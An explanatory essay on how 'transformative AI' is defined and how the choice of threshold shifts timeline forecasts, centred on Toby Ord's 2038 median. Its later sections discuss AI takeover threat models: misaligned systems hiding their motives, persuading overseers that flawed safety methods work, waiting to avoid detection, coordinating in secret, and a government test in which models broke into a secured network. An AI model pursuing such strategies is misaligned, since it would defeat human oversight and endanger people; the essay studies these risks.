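# Defining transformative AI by takeover capability and the rate of scientific progress, and what the definition does to timeline forecasts

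## The term "transformative AI" and how to read a timeline forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and people who fund research, write policy or work on AI safety plan around the predicted dates. These dates, called AI timelines, range from next year to the next century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will advance, but also because forecasters use the term for different events and reduce their forecasts to a single year in different ways.

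### Where the term came from

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, when it was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky described this plan as a larger bet than the organisation was placing on any other cause that year. To justify it, he needed a way to say how much AI might matter. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his comparison because they were among the most significant developments in history. He defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition at least as big as either revolution, and thought there was a serious possibility that AI could do this.

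Other terms already in use compared machines with humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed threshold. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks, and "high-level machine intelligence" means AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Karnofsky objected that these comparisons leave out cases a funder should care about. For example, an AI system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many other human abilities. A definition based on the size of the change AI causes includes such a system, and it also lets the funder set aside arguments about whether a machine could be conscious.

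Under the looser term, transformative AI could arrive before AGI if some routes to a transformation don't require replicating most of what human brains do. This affected Karnofsky's forecast from the start. The most useful survey he knew of had asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, and their answers implied a 10% chance of it within twenty years. He considered high-level machine intelligence mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, so he took the survey as modest support for his claim that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He had major reservations about the survey, since he thought most respondents were answering off the cuff.

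Karnofsky admitted that the short definition leaves a great deal to judgement, and he added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative under it if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages.
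- It is an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but that neither strictly implies the other. For example, if AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 at the same cost as human workers, but every government banned its use, it would meet the jobs condition as soon as it worked, but no transition would follow.

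### How loosely people use it

According to Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, most people who came across the short definition took it to mean something much smaller than intended. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the two world wars or the Scientific Revolution. But Karnofsky had given a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution as an example of what might qualify, so the bar was not quite fixed even within Open Philanthropy.

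In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argued more generally that existing definitions were too broad for forecasting. One, from the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, described AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, which leaves open what counts as radical. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution avoids defining "transformative" with a near-synonym, but they found it "far from obvious" what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about a change of that size. Meanwhile, other writers were applying the word to effects that AI was already having on business.

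Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed two levels. *Transformative AI* leads to change comparable to that from a single general-purpose technology, which is economists' term for a technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, that spreads through the whole economy and spurs further invention. *Radically transformative AI* leads to change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. At both levels, the change has to be irreversible in some important part of society. How radical it is depends on how many areas of life it affects, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons, for example, altered conflict between great powers suddenly and permanently, but affected far fewer parts of life than electricity did. The industrial revolution ranks high on all of these measures. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds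 to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative AI.

This clears up a confusion about scale but helps less with naming a date, because "comparable to electricity" is hardly easier to pin to a year than "comparable to the industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone conceded that because the levels refer to outcomes in society, nobody can say for certain beforehand which AI systems belong to which level. Similarly, according to LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review from a legal research institute, people may only be able to judge whether AI was transformative after it has spread through the economy. The review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Its definitions of "transformative AI" include software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster and AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of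 superintelligence, a definition that today's chatbots arguably already meet.

Economists have since adopted the term without agreeing on its meaning. The publisher's description of NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies, opens with the question of what happens when machines can think as well as humans or better, which is close to the comparison Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth, far too little to count as an industrial revolution.

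The vague terms may still be useful. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, defends them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) by comparing them to the edge of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, for example by roping themselves together, even though once they are in the mist they can't say at which step they entered it. Ord thinks AGI is now at this stage, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify. The analogy seems right about planning, but it also shows why vague terms make it harder to judge forecasts. As Ord admits, forecasters may have trouble saying in which year an event happened, even after it has.

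### Capability thresholds and effect thresholds

A forecast needs a threshold, which is the condition that must be met for the event to count as having happened. A capability threshold concerns what AI systems are able to do, whether or not they have done it. An effect threshold requires a change in the world, such as faster growth or mass unemployment.

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system becomes able to do everything a bookkeeper does, equally well and for the same money. Firms still have to try the software, auditors have to decide whether they trust it, and existing contracts have to run out, so AI doesn't put half of all bookkeepers out of work until 2034. Two forecasters who both foresaw all of this correctly would give dates six years apart if one was asked when AI would be *able* to replace bookkeepers and the other was asked when it would have put half of them out of work.

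The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry treats AGI and superintelligence as names for capabilities and transformative AI as a name for effects. That fits Karnofsky's short definition but not his detailed one. His condition about jobs is a capability threshold. His condition about scientists concerns what the AI can do, but it also requires that people later credit the resulting technology with a historic transition, so nobody could confirm it on the day. In a footnote, Muehlhauser suggests another possible date, when the transformation becomes more or less guaranteed. For the industrial revolution, he thinks this may have happened by 1810, although most of its impact was still to come. He expected that AI might "lock in" a transformation within a few decades, but did not necessarily expect the transformation itself in that time.

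Capability thresholds and effect thresholds are both hard to check. Developers can test a capability directly, but they may keep the system secret, and people can argue about whether the test covers the whole job. Effects appear in public statistics, but only after a delay, and someone then has to show that AI caused them. The effects may also come before the capability. Karnofsky pointed out that human scientists working with AI might make faster progress than AI could alone. If so, science could speed up a good deal before any AI system could do the research without them.

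### What a forecast contains

Someone who doesn't know when an event will happen can still say how likely each date is. A full timeline forecast is therefore a probability distribution, in which the forecaster divides 100% among the possible dates and leaves a share for "never". Here is an invented one for some AI event, as a forecaster might draw it up at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that the event happens in the period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
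|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 14% | 29% |
| 2030 | 11% | 40% |
| 2031 | 8% | 48% |
| 2032 | 6% | 54% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 74% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The *mode* is the most likely single year, here 2029. The *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total reaches 48% at the end of 2031 and passes 50% during 2032, so the median falls in 2032. The *80% interval* leaves a 10% chance that the event happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later. Here it runs from about the middle of 2028 to the end of 2060.

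Statisticians call this shape right-skewed because the long tail lies to the right, among the late dates. Timelines naturally have this shape because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after the most likely date. Here the tail puts the median three years after the mode. The forecast also has no average date, because any chance of "never" makes one impossible to compute.

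Suppose our forecaster has to give a journalist one year. She could say 2029, but she thinks there is a 71% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year. If she says 2032, many readers will take her to mean 2031 to 2033, and she gives that span only about a fifth of her probability. She could also truthfully say that the event might come within three years (a 29% chance), or that it will probably take more than five (a 52% chance), and people would place her in opposite camps depending on which remark they heard. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the public disagreement over short and long timelines is of this kind.

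Newspapers have made a version of this mistake. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely year with newer figures based on medians. On the invented distribution above, that comparison would make the forecast look three years later even though the forecaster had not changed her mind. The group's views had changed, but the fair comparison is between medians. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, the median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

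Kokotajlo's full distribution from that period, as Forethought reproduces it, looks much like the invented one. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the graph and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this slightly undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years".

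Ord's median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with what humanity wants. Kokotajlo's 2030 is also a median, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the eight-year gap. Ord may expect AI to improve more slowly. Or the two men may expect much the same future, in which AI as good as the top experts arrives some years before AI that meets Ord's condition. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord often sees in discussions of timelines, including using the same words to forecast very different things.

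## Toby Ord's definition: able to take over, and doubling the rate of progress

Ord chose his threshold to mark how long people working on AI have before it is too late for their work to matter. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that most plans should produce results before AI changes civilisation dramatically, because the changes would probably disrupt any results that came later. The clearest case is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Even a perfect method is useless if researchers find it after a misaligned system has taken control. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, Ord called his threshold "the deadline for alignment".

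### Why Ord does not forecast AGI

The arrival of AGI is a poor event to forecast for this purpose. Suppose a company builds a system that can do anything a human researcher can, but each copy needs so much computing power that the company can run only fifty. Many people would call that AGI, but fifty extra researchers would hardly change the world. Ord told Wiblin that he has a later time in mind, when the change would stand out even to someone looking at the whole of human history.

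The term "AGI" is also not much help now that AGI is so close. Ord compares the situation to hikers approaching a cloud, where being inside the cloud stands for AGI and being above it for superintelligence. Both ideas help the hikers plan in the valley, but they are much less useful in the haze at the cloud's edge.

By July, Ord thought AGI had become a hazy target for forecasts, because it was unclear whether current models already qualified. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the full conversation from 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation where Wiblin works, he says he wouldn't call current models AGI but couldn't prove somebody wrong who did. The models could prove new mathematical results, but he didn't think they could run a café at a profit, and people used to assume that any machine that could do the first could also do the second. So he looks instead to a more advanced level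 of AI, "somewhere towards superintelligence".

Different plans have different deadlines, though. An alignment researcher has until AI is able to take over. Someone training for a profession needs it to exist for long enough to make the training worthwhile. Someone campaigning for a pause may have less time than either. Wiblin told Ord that he now talks less about when AGI will arrive than about when AI will start improving itself. If nobody could stop that process once it started, a pause would have to come before then, which might be well before AI could take over. Ord's threshold is a compromise between these kinds of deadlines, and it fits alignment best.

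### The forecast

Ord's median for transformative AI in this sense is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. He also gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. Counting from the essay's publication, his forecast looks like this:

| Date | Years after the essay | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 3 | 10% |
| Early 2031 | 5 | About 20% |
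| 2038 | About 12 | 50% |
| About 2126 | 100 | 90% |

The distribution is heavily skewed to the right. Ord's chance of transformative AI arriving averages about 4% a year between 2031 and 2038. It averages less than half a percent a year over the following 88 years, but together those years account for 40% of the total probability.

He gave the same median in July. He said he couldn't rule out that transformative AI would arrive within nine months, or even that it had already arrived in secret, although he thought both unlikely. He also said it could well arrive before the end of the current US presidential term but probably wouldn't. That term ends in January 2029, close to the early end of his interval, so "could well" here means a chance of a little under 10%, much lower than many listeners would have guessed.

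The interval is wide mainly because experts disagree. Ord points out that when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other's view to be more accurate about half the time. Anyone who names a narrow range of years is treating nearly all of the experts as wrong, including economists and psychologists whose evidence an AI specialist may not know how to judge. This is a good argument against a narrow range, but not a reason to prefer 2038 to 2033 or 2045.

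80,000 Hours details Ord's reasons for a date as late as 2038. Computing power for AI has grown quickly partly because companies spent more of their money on it, and partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could switch production from phone chips to AI chips. Neither can go on for long, so Ord expects growth to slow around 2030. Developers have also already used most of the books and scientific papers ever written as training material, and another year's worth adds little. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, but even if that trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to transformative AI. Finally, governments might ban the technology. Ord thinks this alone gives at least a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by 2040. He includes this possibility because he is forecasting when such AI *will* exist, not when people could build it.

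Ord gave all of these reasons when Wiblin asked why *AGI* might take until 2040, so they don't depend on his choice of threshold. His median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's partly because he uses a different threshold, and partly because he expects slower progress towards any threshold.

Ord applies his forecast to the decision to write a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. His forecast gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the author's best alternative is a quick project worth half as much as the book, the book is still the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best option about half the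 time after this discount. He adds that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so quick work may be worth more than it seems.

The calculation is rough, since it treats a late book as worthless and an early one as worth the same whenever it appears. But it shows why the threshold matters, because the 20% has to be the chance that books stop mattering. Suppose our author instead used a forecast that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and gave up. If AGI then arrived on time but changed little for a decade, she would have abandoned a worthwhile book.

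### "Or" and "and"

Ord describes his threshold in two different ways in the essay. Early on, he calls it the point at which AI is capable enough to bring dramatic changes to civilisation, and gives three examples, any one of which would be enough: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He adds, "Something like that." His own forecast leaves out unemployment and requires both of the other conditions, so it is for AI that could take over if misaligned and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

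In the interview, Ord kept both conditions. He described AI that could take over the world, then said it would "also" be moving science and technology forward twice as fast as before. The 2038 median therefore applies to the definition that requires both.

Ord may have meant his list of three as rough descriptions of the same upheaval, not as a definition. If all three came true within a few months of each other, the choice between "or" and "and" would hardly matter. But he has since accepted that they could come true at different times, and then the choice matters a good deal, because transformative AI arrives at the earlier of two events with "or" and at the later one with "and".

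Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Say that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to take over by 2035, and a 50% chance that it will have doubled the rate of progress by then. The chance of at least one event follows from a standard rule:

P(either) = P(takeover capability) + P(doubling of progress) − P(both)

The forecaster still has to decide how closely the events are linked. If they are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change her estimate for the other, the chance of both is 40% × 50% = 20%, and the chance of either is 40% + 50% − 20% = 70%. If they are linked as closely as these numbers allow, every future in which AI can take over by 2035 is also one in which the rate of progress has doubled. The chance of both is then 40%, and the chance of either is 50%.

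| Link between the events | Chance of either by 2035 ("or") | Chance of both by 2035 ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 70% | 20% |
| As tight as possible | 50% | 40% |

So the same beliefs about AI can produce a 70% or a 20% chance of "transformative AI by 2035", depending on whether the definition joins the two events with "or" or "and". The real link between the events probably lies somewhere between the two rows. Better AI would bring both closer, but each also has separate obstacles. Scientific progress might be held up by laboratory work and clinical trials, for example, while a takeover might depend on how well people defend their computer systems. Adding more events to the definition widens the gap between "or" and "and". If mass unemployment were a third independent event with a 30% chance, the chance of at least one event would rise to 79%, and the chance of all three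 would fall to 6%.

The same reasoning puts limits on forecasts that Ord doesn't state. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, so a 50% chance of both by 2038 means at least a 50% chance that AI can take over by then, and at least a 50% chance that the rate of progress has doubled. Ord's separate medians for these events must therefore be 2038 or earlier. If he had given 2038 as his median for the version with "or", both medians would have to be 2038 or later. His 1 in 5 chance within five years likewise means that he must give each event at least a 20% chance by early 2031.

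This is a problem if the threshold is used as a deadline. If AI becomes able to take over in 2034 but doesn't double the rate of progress until 2039, transformative AI arrives in 2039 by Ord's definition, but alignment researchers ran out of time in 2034. If progress doubles in 2034 and AI becomes able to take over in 2039, the researchers do have until 2039. They may get more done in the last five years because AI is helping them, though Ord doubts that they would gain as much as the people making AI more powerful. In both cases, their deadline is the date when AI becomes able to take over, and Ord's date is either the same or later. For planning alignment work, 2038 is therefore better treated as a late estimate. How late depends on the lag between the two events, for which Ord gives no figure.

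Requiring both conditions still has some merit, because each excludes cases that the other would let in. Karnofsky's imagined system that reads the scientific literature and designs experiments might double the rate of progress without being able to seize power. Conversely, a developer might own a system that could seize power but use it only for a few secret projects, so that science continued at its usual speed. Few people would deny that AI was transforming the world if it met both conditions. The drawback is that Ord combines a capability threshold with an effect threshold, so his date includes the time needed to put AI to work in research as well as the time needed to build it.

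### Measurable thresholds and useful ones

When Ord shared the essay online, one reader objected that his three examples were no clearer than AGI. The reader didn't know how anyone would establish that AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. The reader also found it unclear how to distinguish permanently unemployable people from merely unemployed ones, and thought that offering several quite different examples made the threshold vaguer. The reader predicted that the examples would become much less useful as the world got close to them, which is what Ord had said about AGI.

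Other readers had similar trouble. In the comments on Forethought's essay on the discussion site LessWrong, one asked whether the 50% referred to the world's population, its workers or only rich countries. About a quarter of the world's workers were farming in 2019, and AI might not affect most of them directly. The reader also asked how to count an office worker who loses her job, moves back to her parents' village and finds work in the shop. Another reader thought the three events were distinct enough to need three probability distributions, each partly dependent on the others. The objection about takeover capability affects Ord's median of 2038, but the questions about unemployment don't, because the definition he used for that forecast leaves unemployment out.

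Ord agreed that the milestones were vague and might be reached at different times, but said he knew of no crisp, checkable definition that would serve the same purpose. He considered using the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which comes from a set of forecasts quoted in his essay. That would be easier to check, but it isn't what he wants to know. Someone who had a date for it would still have to forecast how long before or after that date alignment has to be solved. The date would also depend on the hardest 1% of jobs. If people insist on a human for 1% of remote jobs, because somebody has to be legally responsible or because clients value the relationship, AI might never reach 99%, even if it could take over the world.

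Ord's point about the second forecast seems right, and it applies to any measurable stand-in. Forecasting a stand-in leaves some uncertainty about when alignment has to be solved, because people still have to estimate the time between the event they can measure and the event they care about. The point about the last 1% is weaker, because a forecaster could ask about 80% of jobs instead. There would still be borderline cases, but they would be more ordinary jobs, and the answer would depend less on a few odd professions.

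Ord hasn't shown, however, that his own definition avoids the second forecast. To reach 2038 he must have some view of how today's measurable trends relate to the ability to take over, but a vague threshold lets him leave that view unstated. Suppose a forecaster said instead that AI will probably be able to do 80% of remote jobs by 2033, and that the ability to take over will follow two to eight years later. Other people could check the first claim in 2033 and argue about the second in the meantime. If Ord's date turns out to be wrong, it will be hard to tell which part of his reasoning failed, and people may not even agree that it was wrong. In July he complained about forecasters whose predictions are so conditional that they will never learn whether they were mistaken. His own condition, that AI could take over if it were misaligned, is open to some of the same complaint, because if the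 AI turns out to be aligned, nobody will observe whether it could have taken over.

The reader's objection is therefore stronger when the aim is to score forecasts than when it is to plan. Ord's 80% interval is 97 years wide, so a dispute over whether AI crossed the threshold in 2037 or 2040 would make little difference to someone choosing a career today. It would matter much more near the early end of the interval. A government deciding in 2029 whether to halt a particular training run would need to know whether the resulting system could take over, and the phrase "something like that" would not help it decide. The cloud analogy allows for this, since the hikers' words serve them well only while they are still in the valley. But Ord's own numbers give a 1 in 5 chance that the threshold is less than five years away.

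One commenter on LessWrong suggested borrowing a method from historians, who also have to date eras without clear boundaries. Common markers for the end of the Middle Ages include the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's Ninety-five Theses in 1517. Their average is about 1480. Forecasters could agree in advance on several measurable events in different areas of life and predict the average of their dates, so that no single event, such as the loss of the last 1% of remote jobs, would decide the result. This would make scoring easier, but the average is a poor deadline for anyone who has to act before the first event. If any one of the four medieval markers is enough, as in Ord's first list, which uses "or", the Middle Ages ended in 1453, whereas requiring all four moves the date to 1517. Someone who had to finish a task before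 the first marker but planned for 1480 would have been 27 years late.

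## Defining it by the ability to take over

Takeover capability, meaning that AI could seize control from humanity if it were misaligned, is half of Ord's definition, but it can also serve as a threshold by itself. The main reason to use it alone is that people can correct a mistake in an AI's goals only while the AI is too weak to stop them. If a weak system tries to copy itself onto machines it isn't supposed to use, its developers can shut it down, study what went wrong and train the next one differently. Once a system is strong enough to take over, people stay in control only if its goals don't lead it to try.

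In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this as the first point at which people rely on an AI's motives to avoid disaster. He doesn't think disaster has to follow. People can learn from smaller failures before then, and they sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising where less is at stake, as with the moon landing. But practice on weaker systems may not teach them enough about stronger ones, especially if the AI is trying to hide its motives.

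### The point of no return

An AI takeover could become impossible to prevent long before it happens. For this reason, Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), proposed dating the "point of no return", when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He quoted Ord, who had similarly said that what matters for existential risks in general is when people can still act, rather than when the disaster happens.

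Kokotajlo gave three hypothetical examples. In the first, a company has safely confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals are about to release their own and can't be talked out of it in time. In the second, much weaker AI systems are earning so much money that no government will slow them down, even though safety research is falling behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and companies can't take the danger seriously.

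Only the first example includes an AI that might be able to take over. In the other two, the point of no return comes before takeover capability. It could also come later, because people might keep improving AI's successors for years if the first AI able to take over were aligned. Takeover capability is therefore only a stand-in for the point of no return, but it is easier to forecast. It depends on the balance of power between AI and people, while a forecaster estimating the point of no return also has to judge whether politics, public debate and alignment research could still recover.

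Kokotajlo admitted that people might lose their influence gradually and might already be losing it. When they lose it also depends on what they want to influence. For example, it is already too late to stop the spread of AI that understands human language, but not too late to stop AI from running all production of computer hardware. Takeover capability avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns only the loss of control over AI.

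### Why economic growth may give no warning

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published in December 2020, Kokotajlo argued that people shouldn't count on growth statistics to warn them before AI can take over. The statistics would give some warning if AI transformed the economy first, but it might not. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities, and those abilities might take different lengths of time to have their effect. He thought that anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

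Suppose that in 2029 AI becomes able to do 30% of the work that people do, but companies need until 2035 to build enough factories and robots for world economic growth to rise noticeably. In 2032, another AI becomes able to win a struggle for political power, and it takes a year to win it. The takeover happens in 2033, two years before growth rises, even though the economically useful abilities came first.

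Kokotajlo had several reasons for thinking that power might change hands faster than the economy grows. To replace most workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. New products take time to design, test and manufacture, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI out of the economy altogether. And a misaligned AI might convince the people in charge that a faulty safety method worked, then wait while it became more powerful, without having to defeat anyone at first.

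Kokotajlo also pointed to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the same trend as in antiquity. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850, so anyone waiting for faster growth as a warning would have been at least 150 years late. He cautioned against relying heavily on this comparison. It shows that a conquest can come before faster growth, but this one took about two centuries, so it is weak evidence that an AI could do the same in a few years.

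One objection is that there are far more ways to be useful than to seize power, so at least some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that growth would rise noticeably only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might well be able to do at least one of the dangerous things. The 30% is a guess, and he accepted that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. Still, his argument shows that normal growth doesn't prove safety. He thought the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than growth.

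### What a system would need

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI that he thinks people should worry about. It has three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
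- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining power over people, for example by getting more computing power or preventing them from turning it off.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the game. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective. The AI can consist of many smaller systems working together.

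In 2021, Carlsmith thought there was about a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build such systems before 2070. He deliberately set a low bar and warned that some systems above it might not be very threatening even in large numbers, so his estimate isn't a forecast of takeover capability. An AI could be the best hacker in the world and understand how power is useful, yet be unable to rule a country. Carlsmith knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger, and he doubted that one existed. His three properties are most useful for identifying systems that are probably not dangerous in this way. He also thought that AI could disempower humanity without being superintelligent and without any particular rate of economic growth.

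### What "were it misaligned" means

An AI whose goals match humanity's can still have takeover capability, meaning that it could take over if it were misaligned, just as a loyal army can be strong enough to overthrow its government. Ord's median of 2038 is therefore not a prediction that AI will take over in 2038.

Applying the condition means imagining that the AI has different goals, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether it would succeed if it tried to take over. It isn't always obvious what "everything else" includes. Suppose a government puts an AI in charge of its military drones because the AI has behaved well in years of testing. With the drones, it could take over. If its goals had been bad from the start, the tests might have exposed them, and the government would never have given it the drones. But tests can miss bad goals, and a deadline for alignment has to allow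 for that, so it makes sense to imagine that the misaligned AI has the drones too.

Ord's definition doesn't set a minimum chance of success, so forecasters also have to choose one. Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position from which AI *would* succeed if it tried. An AI with a 30% chance of success falls short of that, but few people would feel safe if it were misaligned. If the chance rose from 5% to 95% over four years, two forecasters who agreed about everything else could give dates several years apart because they had different minimums in mind.

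Whether an AI could take over depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. Carlsmith points out, for instance, that an AI's hacking skills matter only relative to the computer security of its time. A model might be able to take over if its developer runs a million copies and many of them manage company networks or automated factories with little supervision. The same model might not be able to if it runs as a thousand closely monitored copies, software companies have used AI to fix most of their security flaws, and rival AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour.

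This means AI could cross the threshold without anyone building a better model, for example because new data centres allow more copies to run or because armies automate their weapons. It could also drop back below the threshold if defences improved. Forecasting takeover capability therefore requires a view on computer security, robotics and military policy as well as on AI research. People could also postpone the date without slowing AI down. Carlsmith thinks they should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take it over.

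### One system or many

The phrase "AI could take over" doesn't specify how many AI systems are involved. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases:

| Who could take over | What it would take | How hard the case is to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Possible to prevent, and worth working towards |
| Several systems working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder |
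| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder still |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point in that time | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and respond |

A group of AI systems is harder to guard against than a single system because people may need some AI systems to protect them from others. Suppose people can control system A only with the help of systems B, C and D. None of the four can take over alone, but all four together might be able to. People could still prevent this by making sure the systems cannot communicate in secret.

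AI systems could also collectively disempower humanity without ever communicating. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself, and another might do the same in a different country a few days later. A war might give many of them an opportunity at once. They could even be enemies, as the European empires were while they colonised much of the world. Carlsmith compares humanity to chimpanzees, who have lost control of their future to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

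The forecast date depends on whether the definition requires a single AI system to be able to take over or AI systems collectively. If one system can take over alone, AI systems collectively can too, so the collective threshold can't come later than the single-system one and may come years earlier. If people always balance one AI against another, a single system might never be able to take over, although a group could.

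The collective threshold seems better for setting a deadline, since people lose control either way. But crossing it is less alarming, because a takeover would require many systems to be misaligned at once. That is easy to imagine for thousands of copies of one model, which would share any flaw from its training, but less likely for unrelated systems built by rival companies.

### Whether anyone could tell

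The only direct test of takeover capability is an attempt to take over. A successful attempt would give the result too late to be useful. A failed attempt would show that this system probably couldn't take over under those conditions, but might not show how close it had come. If no attempt happened, the AI might be unable to take over, unwilling, or waiting for a better chance. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to make fewer doomed attempts, because they can better predict when people would catch them. Better judgement, as well as better goals, could therefore explain a long period without attempts.

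Researchers can instead look for some of the abilities that a takeover would require. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they give a model a harmful task in a controlled setting and see whether it can do it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

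*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold out much longer.

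The test differed from a real attack in that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Turning off a model's own tendency to refuse makes sense in a test of takeover capability, because a misaligned model might not refuse. But a misaligned model would still have to get past any filters that the company runs outside the model, which are part of the world's defences. It would also face people trying to stop it, so the lack of defenders makes the result less informative about a takeover.

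The same models show why capability and alignment need separate measurements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries. It is also much better at breaking into networks. If both findings are right, the newer model is less likely to attempt a takeover but closer to being able to carry one out.

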